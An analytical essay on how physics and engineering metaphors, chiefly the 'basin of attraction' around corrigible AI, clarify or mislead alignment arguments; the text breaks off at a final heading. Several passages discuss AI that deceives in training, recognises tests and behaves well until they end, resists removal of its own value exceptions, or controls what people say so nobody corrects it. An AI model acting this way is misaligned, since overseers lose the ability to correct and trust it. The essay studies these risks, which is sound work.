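# Engineering and physics metaphors in AI alignment: when they clarify and when they mislead

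## What a metaphor carries from one subject to another

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to do what the people responsible for it intend, including in situations they did not foresee. The field is young and has few technical terms of its own, so its writers borrow from older ones. They call a model's good behaviour "brittle" if a small change undoes it, and an assumption "load-bearing" if an argument fails without it. They write of a "basin of attraction" around systems that accept correction, and of a "phase transition" when a system's behaviour changes abruptly. In physics and engineering, these terms have exact meanings that let people draw conclusions from them. An engineer who knows that a rod is brittle can infer that it will snap with little bending beforehand. Whether a similar inference holds for a language model depends on what the model and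 the rod have in common, which is an empirical question.

Most of these systems are neural networks, which are long calculations that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The numbers inside the calculation are called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. To train a network, developers choose a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. A program then adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data, for instance to make it refuse dangerous requests. People don't write the weights by hand and can't simply read them to learn what a model will do in a new situation, which is probably one reason metaphors are so common.

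### Shared, unshared and unexamined features

The philosopher Mary Hesse, in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), gave terms for sorting such likenesses. An analogy takes words from one subject, the source, and applies them to another, the target. The features the two are known to share make up the positive analogy, and their known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy is everything else that is true of the source but that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the target. Hesse took the terms "positive" and "negative" from the economist John Maynard Keynes (Norton, 2011, *Analogy*).

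The history of heat shows a feature moving between these categories. Investigators in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries found that heat passes from hotter places to colder ones much as a fluid spreads from where it is dense to where it is thin, so this feature was part of the positive analogy. A fluid is also conserved, meaning that its total amount stays the same as it moves. Conservation of heat was part of the neutral analogy, and many people accepted it because heat resembled a fluid so well in other ways. By the middle of the nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat and mechanical work convert into each other, so heat is not conserved, and conservation became part of the negative analogy.

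Hesse concluded that the whole analogy then became unacceptable, because conservation is central to the behaviour of fluids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) raises a fair objection to this rule, which is that whether a difference is essential depends on the argument. Heat conduction and fluid flow still obey laws of the same mathematical form. An engineer can safely use the analogy to calculate how fast a wall loses heat, since no heat turns into work inside the wall. In a steam engine, some heat does turn into work, so treating heat as a conserved fluid would lead to serious errors.

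Hesse also held that the shared features should be causally connected, in the source, to the further feature that someone wants to infer in the target. Without some such connection, an analogy can be exact and still support no inference. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives the example of comparing swans with line segments. "Has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. In both cases, everything bears the relation to itself, the relation runs both ways, and if A bears it to B and B bears it to C, then A bears it to C. But the fact that swans of the same colour gather in groups gives no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do.

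In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) proposed that which features people carry over depends on the form of the knowledge, not its content. She separated attributes, which describe one object ("yellow", "hot"), from relations, which connect two or more ("attracts", "revolves around"). In an analogy, people carry over the relations but not the attributes. The standard example, which *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) works through in detail, compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system. Electrons correspond to planets and the nucleus to the sun. The analogy doesn't require the nucleus to be yellow, because color is an attribute.

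Some relations carry over more readily than others. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, yet people who compare an atom to the solar system import "more massive than" and drop "hotter than". Gentner explains this by systematicity, the principle that people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. The difference in mass helps determine which body circles which, but the difference in temperature does not. The connected system can be written as an equation. The gravitational force between the sun and a planet is *Gmm′/R²*, where *m* and *m′* are the two masses, *R* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The electrical force between nucleus and electron has the same form, with electric charges in place of masses.

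In the force law, the counterpart of a planet's mass is the electron's charge. But the lighter body does most of the moving because of inertia, and for inertia the counterpart of mass is mass. One feature of the source therefore has two counterparts in the target, depending on which relation is in use. Anyone who reasons from only one of them throughout will get some answers wrong.

The psychological evidence for the theory is fairly good. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults tend to keep relations and omit attributes when they interpret an analogy, and that they judge analogies sounder when the two sides share a connected structure. Surface resemblance, though, affects which analogies people think of in the first place. Gentner's 2025 entry on analogy in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino (2015), who asked people to argue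 persuasively about a scenario that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70% of them drew on the film when the scenario also looked like it on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. A comparison may therefore come to mind easily because of surface similarities, so that ease is poor evidence that the relations match.

Even a close match of relations does not make an inference sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inferring that Mars might support simple life because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars is very cold, so it matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But the case for life is stronger for ancient Mars, because cold makes life less likely. Recognizing this requires knowing how cold affects microbes, and we can't learn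 that by comparing structures.

The analogies so far have joined two subjects that people could also describe separately. The philosopher Richard Boyd considered cases where the target has no adequate vocabulary yet. Boyd (1979), in *Metaphor and theory change*, argued that an important class of metaphors, which he called theory-constitutive, belongs to the working content of scientific theories, and that scientists use them to fit their language to the causal structure of the world. When psychologists first described thinking as "information processing", for example, they had no plainer way to state the theory. As Cummiskey (2010) explains Boyd's idea in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, the metaphor gives a new term enough meaning to constrain how a community uses it before research has established what it refers to.

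This is the best defence of borrowed words in a young field, and some alignment terms may well be of this kind. But Boyd was writing about relatively mature sciences, where experiments can correct a term that fits badly. Such metaphors are also open-ended. Boyd (1993), a later printing of the chapter, starts from the philosopher Max Black's view that a metaphor applies a set of commonplaces about one subject to another, without fixing which likenesses the speaker means. Two researchers can therefore use the same borrowed word and agree with each other's sentences while having different likenesses in mind.

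### Electricity as water and as a crowd

Electricity is a good example because people commonly picture it in two ways and the correct answers are known. They picture either water flowing through pipes or a crowd pushing through passages and gates. For the crowd, Gentner and Gentner used mice running on a race course, with shouted encouragement from a loudspeaker. The parts correspond as follows.

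| Role | Water | Crowd | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What moves | water | mice | electric charge |
| What drives it | pump or reservoir | loudspeaker | battery |
| Strength of the drive | pressure | forward push of the mice | voltage |
| What holds it back | narrow stretch of pipe | gate in a barrier | resistor |
| Degree of hindrance | narrowness of the pipe | narrowness of the gate | resistance |
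| Amount passing per second | flow rate | mice passing per second | current |

The water picture is useful because pressure and flow are proportional, as voltage and current are. In Ohm's law for circuits, *V = IR*, the voltage across a resistor equals the current through it times its resistance. Poiseuille's law for smooth flow in a pipe has the same form, with the pressure difference equal to the flow rate times a constant that depends on the pipe and the fluid.

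The pictures differ once there are two batteries or two resistors. A 6-volt battery and a 3-ohm resistor give a current of 2 amperes. Adding a second battery in series, connected end to end with the first, raises the voltage to 12 and the current to 4 amperes. Adding it in parallel, connected alongside the first, leaves the voltage at 6 and the current at 2 amperes. Adding a second resistor in series instead doubles the resistance and halves the current to 1 ampere. Adding it in parallel gives the charge another path and raises the total current to 4 amperes. Beginners usually get the series cases right by assuming that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less, but that assumption fails for both parallel cases.

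Comparing batteries to water reservoirs makes it clear how they combine. Stacking one tank on top of another doubles the height of the water, which doubles the pressure at the outlet. Putting the tanks side by side leaves the height and pressure unchanged. Resistors are easier to understand as gates that a crowd must pass through. Two gates in a row slow the crowd down, while two side by side let twice as many people through. One person Gentner and Gentner interviewed started with the water analogy and wrongly predicted that parallel resistors would reduce the current. When the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd instead, the same person quickly worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

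Each picture also fails in places. The crowd has no good counterpart for a battery, since imagining two loudspeakers doesn't show whether they push harder end to end than side by side. Water pours out of a cut pipe, whereas cutting a wire stops the current. Flow is proportional to pressure only while the water moves smoothly, and in turbulent flow it takes more than twice the pressure to double the flow. The water picture is accurate for parallel resistors, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more water than one. People still make the mistake about them because they think of a narrow pipe as an obstacle and conclude that two obstacles must be worse than one.

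Gentner and Gentner tested whether such pictures change what people infer or only supply words for conclusions reached in some other way. They gave 36 high-school and college students, none of whom had studied much physical science, a booklet showing a simple circuit and the four combinations of paired batteries and resistors. For each combination, the students marked whether the current and the voltage would be greater than, equal to or less than in the simple circuit. Afterwards they reported what they had pictured. The analysis included only students who had used one picture throughout and, among those who had pictured water, only those who could answer two questions about reservoirs. That left seven students who had pictured water and eight who had pictured a crowd.

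As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did better on resistors than on batteries. Gentner and Gentner report this crossover as statistically significant at the 5% level, with an F statistic of 4.53 on 1 and 13 degrees of freedom. The usual cut-off is 4.67, so the result falls just short of significance. It also comes from 15 of the 36 students, who had chosen their own pictures and described them only after answering.

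Another experiment removed the element of choice by teaching students an analogy. Eighteen students read a page that explained Ohm's law using mice (seven students), water driven by a pump (six) or water from a reservoir (five). The mice group did better on parallel resistors. In that group, 93% of answers put the current at greater than or equal to that of a single resistor, against 63% in the two water groups combined, a significant difference. This scoring is generous, since "equal" is wrong. On a separate task that counted only "greater", the figures were 71% for mice, 50% for the pump and 40% for the reservoir, and the differences were not significant. The voltage results are better evidence. Parallel resistors leave the voltage unchanged, and 86% of the mice group's answers were correct, against 42% for the pump and 50% for the reservoir.

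Contrary to the prediction, the reservoir group did not excel at parallel batteries. It got 40% of the voltage questions right, compared with 64% for the mice group and 33% for the pump group. On the other task, the mice group scored 86%, significantly better than both water groups, although the mice picture has no proper counterpart for a battery.

Gentner and Gentner also tested what the students knew about water and mice. On questions about the rate of flow of water or mice, the reservoir group scored 35%, the pump group 42% and the mice group 32%. In later interviews, even college-educated people said that water rushes out strongly at the start of a pipe and weakens along the way, which is also the common mistake about electric current. The students could not carry over a distinction they had never grasped, which explains why the reservoir analogy did not help, but not why the mice group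 did so well with batteries. With samples this small, the two experiments together give moderate support to the idea that an analogy shapes what people infer. They also suggest that anyone who borrows from physics with only a loose memory of it risks carrying over their errors about physics.

### Five questions for a borrowed word

Some writers dispute whether alignment arguments should use metaphors at all, but readers can check a metaphor without settling that dispute. Five questions cover most of what needs checking.

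1. What in the target plays each role?
2. Which relation between the roles does the writer claim?
3. What observation would show that the relation is absent?
4. Which step of the argument uses the relation?
5. Has anyone looked?

The comparison of electricity to water in a pipe is easy to spell out and test. Pressure corresponds to voltage, flow rate to current, and the narrowness of the pipe to resistance. The claimed relation is that current rises in proportion to voltage, which people have tested since Georg Ohm's work in the 1820s. Doubling the voltage across a metal wire held at a steady temperature doubles the current. In the filament of a light bulb, the current less than doubles, because the filament's resistance rises as it heats up. Someone who uses the proportion to predict the bulb's current at double the voltage will therefore get too high a figure, but the comparison can still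 be used to explain that a battery drives a current, since that doesn't depend on the proportion.

These questions are based partly on the philosopher Paul Bartha's account of analogy, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Bartha requires a clear connection, within the source, between the features already known to be shared and the feature to be inferred. He also requires that no critical difference prevent the same connection from holding in the target. Which differences are critical depends on the inference, so we have to find the step that uses the connection before we can judge whether a mismatch matters.

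Norton gives a good reason to include the question of whether anyone has looked, obvious as it may seem. Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, and that an analogy is itself a factual claim about two systems, which investigators must establish case by case. Handbooks of logic warn against "false analogy", but their examples look false only because the reader already knows how things turned out. The warning would not have helped a physicist in 1800 who thought heat was a fluid. When Galileo inferred mountains on the moon from moving shadows, the inference was justified because light travels in straight lines there as it does on Earth. Comparing them to mountains on Earth was a convenient way of saying so.

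How many of the questions a writer has to answer depends on how they use the word. Sometimes it is an illustration. The instructions for a miniature lamp kit sold in 1976, which Gentner and Gentner quote, compare wires to pipes and volts to pressure. An illustration like this needs little more than a reasonably clear set of roles, because the lamp still lights if the comparison fails at some point.

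A borrowed word can also express a hypothesis. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. He knew that pointed metal attracts the electrical fluid, but not whether it attracts lightning, and he concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Franklin knew of no causal link between the shared features and the attraction to points, so his argument would have failed Hesse's causal requirement, but he had identified something to test and a way to test it. In 1752 experimenters in France set up a pointed iron rod and drew sparks from it as a storm passed.

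A metaphor needs to meet a higher standard when it serves as a premise, so that a conclusion depends on the likeness and no separate evidence supports it. Nineteenth-century physicists knew that sound waves travel through air and water waves through water. They had good evidence that light is a wave, so they concluded that it must also have a medium, which they called the ether. Norton counts the ether among the classic failures of analogy, since it fared poorly after Einstein introduced the theory of relativity. It was clear what corresponded to what in the analogy, and the shared features were real, but the physicists had no independent evidence that a wave of this kind needs a medium.

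A writer can pass from one use to another without noticing, because the word stays the same. One way to catch the change is to replace the word with a literal description and see whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose a researcher finds that a little fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing dangerous requests, and calls the refusals brittle. The finding still holds without that word. If the researcher adds that the refusals will therefore give way suddenly and without warning, that claim comes from what is known about glass and cast iron, and it needs its own measurements. Boyd's theory-constitutive metaphors are harder to test this way, since there may be no literal description. Until there is one, the safest course is to handle the word as Franklin handled the electrical fluid, and to state what experiment would count against it.

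## The "basin of attraction" around correctable AI

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept and assist correction by the people responsible for it. In the narrowest sense, a corrigible system lets people switch it off. In *Corrigibility* (2017), Paul Christiano uses the word more broadly, for a system that helps its builders find and fix their mistakes, keeps them informed about its behaviour and leaves them in control of their resources. Writers on the subject call the person who corrects the system the overseer or the principal.

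Corrigibility differs from good behaviour in general. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of a principal who tells an AI to throw away all the food in a pantry. If the AI donates the unexpired cans to a food bank instead, it is not being corrigible, because it is pursuing something other than the principal's power to direct it. An AI does act corrigibly when it notices an open refrigerator, closes the door so that the food won't spoil, and then reports this in case someone left it open on purpose.

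Many alignment researchers expect AI systems to lack corrigibility unless someone deliberately builds it in. A system that pursues almost any goal will achieve less of it if people switch the system off or give it a different goal, so a capable system has a reason to resist both. If developers could build corrigibility in, they could correct their other mistakes later. Christiano also claimed that corrigibility has "a broad basin of attraction" around it, meaning that a system that developers made only roughly corrigible would become more so over time.

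### What the term means in dynamics

Mathematicians use "basin of attraction" for systems that change according to a rule. The state space is the set of all states the system can be in, and the rule determines the next state from the present one. For a marble in a bowl, the state is the marble's position and speed, and the rule comes from gravity and friction. The marble's stable end state is at rest at the bottom, where it returns after a small push in any direction. The basin of attraction of that end state is the set of starting states that lead to it.

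A basin can have a sharp edge. Repeatedly squaring 0.9 gives 0.81, 0.66, 0.43 and soon values close to 0. Repeatedly squaring 1.1 gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14 and then values that grow without limit. Zero is a stable end state of this process, and its basin is every number between −1 and 1.

When a state has several coordinates, the end state must attract from every direction. Close to the end state, multiplying the displacement by a fixed matrix at each step usually approximates the rule. The matrix's eigenvalues are, in simple cases, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks displacements along certain directions. Small displacements all die away eventually if every eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size, but if even one is larger than 1, nearly all displacements eventually grow, however strongly the system corrects itself in the other directions.

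A system inside a basin of attraction doesn't need to be aimed exactly or steered further to reach the end state, but the basin may be narrow and the end state may be bad.

### How correction is supposed to feed on itself

Christiano argues that most agents, meaning systems that choose actions based on preferences, would prefer to build successors that share their own preferences. If developers gave such an agent a slightly distorted version of what they want, it would pass the distortion on. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences, even though it may be partly mistaken about what those are. It needs little knowledge to act on this, because an agent with a rough idea of what the overseer wants also knows that the overseer would like that idea improved.

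In a later discussion, one commenter gave the example of an AI that follows instructions only when people ask politely. Its developers could fix this flaw by politely asking it to turn itself into an AI that follows all instructions.

Christiano thought a series of AI systems that each design the next was like someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who stays on course unless they jump to a completely different part of the landscape. He contrasted this with the pessimistic view that the series is like someone walking along a balance beam, who could fall off at any moment. A ravine differs from a basin because its sides push a walker back towards the middle but leave them free to move along its length. That suits the argument, in which the systems keep growing more capable while their errors about the overseer's preferences shrink. But the pull applies only to some kinds of change, so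 anyone using the metaphor has to specify which kinds.

Christiano called the argument informal and stated several limits. Some small changes to a mind would surely lead to a fall, so designers have to build agents whose likely successors all stay in the ravine-like part of the landscape. An agent that accepts correction only because it shares the overseer's long-term goals has no such protection, since a slight difference in goals would make them adversaries. Finally, an agent that learns corrigibility from examples may fail in situations unlike those examples. Christiano left that problem to other methods, chiefly adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. Much of the later criticism is about this last limit.

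The overseer can also be wrong. Wei Dai (2022), in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, points out that overseers may give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or misjudge which new experiences are safe. The overseer and a corrigible AI then form a system whose values are a distorted version of what the overseer would value on reflection. For that system to reach the undistorted values, there must be a basin around them too. But if that basin exists, an AI trained to learn human values directly could also fall into it, and Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility is much weaker.

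In reply to Dai, one commenter guessed that both basins are very thin in some dimensions and thick in others, so much depends on how careful people are. Another argued that corrigibility at least avoids permanently locking in the wrong preferences. Dai doubted this, because an overseer with bad habits of thought could lock them in anyway. A third asked whether the process has one end state or several, and described a terrible one that is stable because the AI controls what every human says, so nobody ever objects to its plans or corrects it.

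In *0. CAST*, Max Harms (2024) made the basin part of a strategy called "Corrigibility as Singular Target" (CAST), which means training an AI to have corrigibility as its only top-level goal. Most goals give an AI a reason to protect them from change. Harms argued that corrigibility is almost the only useful goal that doesn't, so a nearly corrigible AI should help its creators make it fully corrigible. Harms disagreed with Christiano's view that corrigibility would come automatically from training an AI to satisfy people's short-term preferences.

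The two versions assign the parts of the metaphor differently.

| Role | Marble in a bowl | Christiano | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | position and speed | an agent's preferences | how corrigible an AI is |
| Rule of motion | gravity and friction | the agent designs its successor | people modify the AI with its help |
| End state | rest at the bottom | an agent with the overseer's preferences | a fully corrigible AI |
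| Source of the pull | the slope of the bowl | the agent's preference for a successor that serves the overseer better | the AI's lack of a reason to protect its goals |

In Harms's version, people do the modifying, so the pull depends on which flaws they notice. Harms also wrote that corrigibility may be "anti-natural", meaning that almost corrigible systems tend to become less corrigible as they learn. It was unclear to Harms which of these opposing forces would be stronger in practice. A basin exists only if the restoring force is stronger, so the 2024 strategy left open whether there was one. Potham and Harms call the idea a hypothesis and propose to train models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion weights, then check whether corrigibility lasts through further training and long periods of use. They report no results.

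### A million directions and one argument

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, objected in 2020 that a broad basin seems improbable in a space with so many dimensions. A network with a million weights can drift in a million separate directions, and for corrigibility to be a basin, drift in every one of them has to correct itself. If each drift had a 99.999% chance of correcting itself, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 22,000.

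Byrnes also worried that an AI that could recover from each of several faults alone might not recover from all of them together. One change might disturb its understanding of what it means for a person to want something, another its grasp of how people communicate, and a third its monitoring of itself. Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose each of two flaws halves at every step but also grows by the other's previous size. If only one flaw is present, with size 1, an observer tracking only that flaw sees it fall to 0.5 after one step. If both start at 1, both rise to 1.5 and then to 2.25.

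The objection's weak point is its assumption that the directions are independent. One commenter observed that similar reasoning would prove that valleys don't exist, since the ground around a valley floor must rise in infinitely many compass directions. Valleys exist because the same geological processes shape the ground in all of those directions. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, added that the objection would work against any property of an AI system, including riskiness. A single reason can establish many claims at once, just as a proof that 1 + 1 is 2 also shows that it isn't 3, 4 or any other number. Christiano's argument is supposed to provide such a reason, which is that the overseer would want any flaw fixed and the AI would help.

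In dynamics, a Lyapunov function serves the same purpose. It is a quantity that keeps falling until the system reaches its end state, wherever the system starts within some region. One example is the total energy of a marble rolling with friction. Anyone who finds such a function does not need to check each direction separately.

Byrnes accepted that training provides something similar for some properties. Adjusting a network's weights to reduce the loss tends to work no matter how many weights there are. But nobody had a loss that measures corrigibility. A corrigible AI and a deceptive one can take the same actions in training for different reasons. They then get the same loss, so reducing it does not favour the corrigible one.

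Byrnes gives an example of a flaw that doesn't correct itself. An AI that adopts its supervisor's attitudes learns how much the supervisor cares about a close friend and comes to care about the friend too. It then decides to help the supervisor with everything except harming that friend. The exception may never come up, so the AI could obey almost every instruction it receives and be almost perfectly corrigible by that measure. But it would resist any attempt to remove the exception, because it doesn't regard the exception as a flaw.

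Shah replied that such drift threatens any goal, and that more intelligent agents should be better at keeping their goals stable. An intelligent agent built from a 95% correct definition of corrigibility would then help its developers reach the full definition. Byrnes agreed that this must be true for some meaning of "95%", but thought the hard part was finding that meaning. Byrnes also pointed out that an AI might become dangerous before it is clever enough to keep its goals stable.

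Another participant distinguished two claims that the word "basin" conflates. The first is that a corrigible AI stays corrigible, and the second is that a roughly corrigible AI moves towards full corrigibility. The first could be true even if the basin were very narrow, but Christiano's optimism depends on the second. The number of dimensions doesn't refute either claim. Shah's reply answers the calculation well, but it covers only flaws that the AI or its overseer would recognise as flaws.

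### Close in corrigibility, far apart in design

In November 2025 Harms published a list of serious flaws in CAST, and the 2024 overview now carries warnings about them. Harms still considered corrigibility a better target than human values. But Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, had convinced Harms that the basin metaphor makes the strategy look easier than it is.

The metaphor suggests a landscape in which an almost corrigible AI lies close to a fully corrigible one. Anyone can draw such a map by placing AI systems according to how corrigible they are. But developers can't move a system around on that map directly. They change its weights, training data or architecture. These changes belong on a different map, where two systems are close if a small change turns one into the other. Systems that are close on one map may be far apart on the other.

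To show that this is possible, Harms gave an extreme case in which neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. A good network would be almost at the end state on the first map but far from it on the second, because the last step would require a different architecture and almost an entirely new mind.

A small change in design can also make an enormous difference to behaviour, as an error in Harms's own work shows. Harms had proposed a formula for the principal's power, which a corrigible AI would try to increase. In simplified form it is

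*power* = E[*v*(*f*(*v′*, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v′*, *v′*))]

Here *v* and *v′* are two sets of values drawn at random, and E is the average over such draws. The outcome *f*(*v′*, *v*) is what the AI brings about when the principal's real values are *v′* but the principal's actions express *v*, and *v*(*x*) is the worth of an outcome *x* according to *v*. Harms subtracted the second term so that a powerless person would score zero. But the real and expressed values always match in that term, and the AI raises its score by making the term as low as possible. The best policy under this formula is therefore to ruin the world whenever people's actions match their values, as they normally do. Dropping the second term removes that incentive, although Harms saw other problems with the shorter formula.

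The objection doesn't rule out a basin. Developers may always be able to make an AI a little more corrigible with a small adjustment, but Harms called this a significant extra assumption and was not confident that it is true. The process Harms described in 2024 also involved changes larger than small adjustments to the weights, and a large change can move a system out of a basin even if the basin exists. In the squaring example, adding 0.2 to a starting value of 0.9 moves it out of the basin.

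### A ship tested on a lake

In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, Gillen (2025) examines the process that is supposed to move an AI towards corrigibility. This process is ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find a problem, understand it and design a fix. Gillen expects it to remove the detectable flaws quickly and then stall before it reaches the important ones.

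The essay compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship. The builder can test it as often as they like, but only on a lake, and must then promise a customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests reveal leaks, drag and poor handling under load, and fixing these is the easy part. The lake cannot produce the stresses of an ocean storm, so the builder has to estimate the largest forces waves can exert and work out how strong each component must be. They also need to allow for salt, sea life, minor collisions and human error. A careful builder can succeed, but only with a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake.

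Machine learning engineers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained or tested in and those it later meets. The lake stands for testing an AI that has little power, has learned little since its training and has not thought about how to improve itself. The storm stands for the same AI after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen lists flaws that might appear only then. The AI could have a desire that it never considered while it had no way to satisfy it. Or it could have habits that look like good values until it examines them and decides to drop them.

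AI developers are worse off than shipbuilders in one respect. The easiest way to get rid of bad behaviour in a neural network is to train against examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but the developers can't tell whether they removed its cause or taught the network to pass the test.

A small calculation shows how the process could look successful and still fail. Suppose an AI has one visible flaw and one hidden flaw, both of size 1, and that perfect corrigibility means both are 0. Each round of testing and repair halves the visible flaw. The hidden flaw grows by 5% a round, perhaps because the AI is becoming more capable. The last column combines the two flaws into the straight-line distance from perfect corrigibility, the square root of the sum of their squares.

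| Rounds completed | Visible flaw | Hidden flaw | Distance from the end state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 1.48 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1.63 | 1.63 |

The AI gets closer to perfect corrigibility for two rounds, then moves away, and by the eighth round it is further from it than it was at the start. The developers see only the second column, which keeps falling, so after ten rounds the AI looks nearly perfect to them.

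The end state in this example is a saddle, not the bottom of a basin. A marble placed towards the front or back of a horse's saddle rolls to the middle, but falls off to one side unless it is exactly on the centre line. The eigenvalues are 0.5 and 1.05, and the second makes the hidden flaw grow by 5% each round. Only AI systems whose hidden flaw is exactly zero reach the end state. On a graph of the two flaws, these systems form a line with no area, so a system with a randomly chosen hidden flaw has no chance of being among them. Starting with a smaller hidden flaw only delays the outcome, and one that starts at 0.001 takes 142 rounds to reach 1.

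The 5% figure is invented, and a slightly different assumption would reverse the conclusion. If each round also removed more than about 4.8% of the hidden flaw, the flaw would shrink and the end state would have a basin. With 5% removed each round, the flaw would take about 277 rounds to halve. If the hidden flaw neither grew nor shrank, the AI would settle at a point with no visible flaw and an unchanged hidden one. This last case is enough for Gillen's argument, because a flaw that has no effect while the ship is on a lake could still sink it in a storm.

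Gillen concludes that this path to AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work) is almost certain to fail. The evidence for such high confidence is thin. It comes from imagining an AI's internal design in detail and counting the changes that would pass every test but cause trouble later. Gillen admits that this method can mislead in either direction, since people can invent implausible flaws or overlook real ones. The argument gives good reason to doubt that passing tests shows convergence, but it does not establish how many hidden flaws a real system would have.

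### Replies and the answers to them

Gillen wrote that the feedback loop would run out of "fuel" but didn't explain what the fuel stood for, although the essay carefully explained the parts of its ship comparison. One commenter read the essay twice without working it out, and suggested several meanings, from the AI's remaining uncertainty about human values to the engineers' luck. Gillen accepted as close enough the suggestion that developers would run out of safe tests that could teach them about unsafe conditions.

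The ship comparison also drew objections. Seth Herd, who broadly agreed with Gillen, suggested that some readers may assume the ocean is much like the lake, in which case building the ship twice as strong as the lake requires would be enough. Another commenter pointed out that shipbuilders don't have to wait ten years to learn about rust. They can leave joints in warm seawater for about a month, which causes ten years' worth of corrosion, and then test their strength. Accelerated tests like this would be valuable for AI too. But shipbuilders know that rust is the problem and roughly what speeds it up, and Gillen thinks AI developers lack that kind of theory.

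Unlike a ship, an AI might report its own defects. One commenter asked why there wouldn't be a middle stage in which the AI has begun to meet new problems and warns its developers before those problems change its aims. Gillen allowed that this could happen but thought many changes would be too quick, just as people usually realise all at once that they no longer endorse a habit. The commenter replied that people often take years to change a habit, and that religious believers tend to lose their faith in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen thought the comparison with lost faith was decent, but added that people in the early stages don't usually know that they are about to change their minds.

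In terms of the calculation, the disagreement is about whether the AI's warnings would remove enough of the hidden flaw in each round. Warnings also help only if developers then fix the flaw. If they instead train the AI until the worrying signs stop, they may remove the evidence without fixing the flaw. Gillen also considers slowing everything down and testing throughout, but this has the same weakness, because an AI that is better at research than people may recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

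Roger Dearnaley, another commenter, argued that a capable and nearly aligned AI would keep correcting itself. Such an AI knows that it is supposed to serve its principal's interests and that it doesn't fully know what those are, so it keeps looking for evidence. Even if it had become very confident, a strong and surprising objection from people should make it reconsider. An AI that reasons well should respond to thirty bits of contrary evidence, which correspond to odds of about a billion to one, by looking for a new explanation instead of assuming a coincidence. As the AI became more capable, it would take over more of the work of correction from people.

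Gillen replied that some nearly aligned systems would correct themselves, but that the worrying flaws are those an AI would keep after thinking about them, like the exception for the supervisor's friend. Gillen also held that an AI which treats corrections purely as evidence stops being correctable once it believes it has learned enough. Dearnaley thought that a good reasoner would always respond to reasonable corrections, and that nobody should expect more. Dearnaley's argument is convincing for an AI with the right aim and the wrong beliefs, but it barely applies to an AI whose aim is slightly wrong, because evidence about what people want does not by itself give that AI a reason to want the same.

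Peter McCluskey (2026), in *Corrigibility Scales To Value Alignment*, responds instead that Gillen's argument shows that alignment is hard, but not that any other target is better. An AI trained to follow human values or a written set of rules could also have hidden flaws. McCluskey expects a period in which an AI is corrigible in situations that resemble its training but not in some unusual ones. During that period, a sensible principal would keep the AI away from unusual situations and use its help to identify the remaining risks and perhaps arrange an international slowdown. One commenter objected that CAST had seemed to offer a high chance of success, and that being the best of several poor options is a much weaker claim. McCluskey's comparison can help someone choose between targets, but it doesn't establish that a basin exists, because a target can be the best available even if its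 end state is a saddle.

If there is a pull towards corrigibility, something inside the AI has to produce it. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes a possible source in human psychology. (IDA is a training scheme that Christiano proposed and Byrnes rejects.) Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval with a trick, but on considering it, Alex immediately imagines Hugh disapproving, and the plan loses its appeal. An AI that judged its plans by its present supervisor's approval might likewise reject plans to manipulate that supervisor. Byrnes offers this as a case study and has no plan for building such an AI. A commenter asked what would correct the imagined approval if it drifted away from what is good. Such drift would be another hidden flaw.

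An experiment could help distinguish a basin from a saddle. One team would plant a known flaw in a model, and a second team, unaware of the flaw, would test and repair the model over several rounds with the model's help. If the flaw shrank from round to round, and the same happened with flaws of very different kinds, that would be evidence for a basin. If the flaw persisted or grew while the model's test results improved, that would be evidence against one. Changing a model's weights at random and checking whether it stays safe doesn't test for a basin, because nothing in that experiment moves the model back.

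## "Safety basins" in the weights of language models

Several teams have randomly changed the weights of language models and checked whether the models stayed safe. They use "safety basin" to mean a region of weight space around a model within which random changes barely affect its measured safety. Weight space has one dimension for each weight, so a model with 7 billion weights is a point in a space of 7 billion dimensions. Anyone with a model's weights and enough computing power can measure this kind of basin, but nobody has measured the one Christiano described.

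### How to draw a landscape

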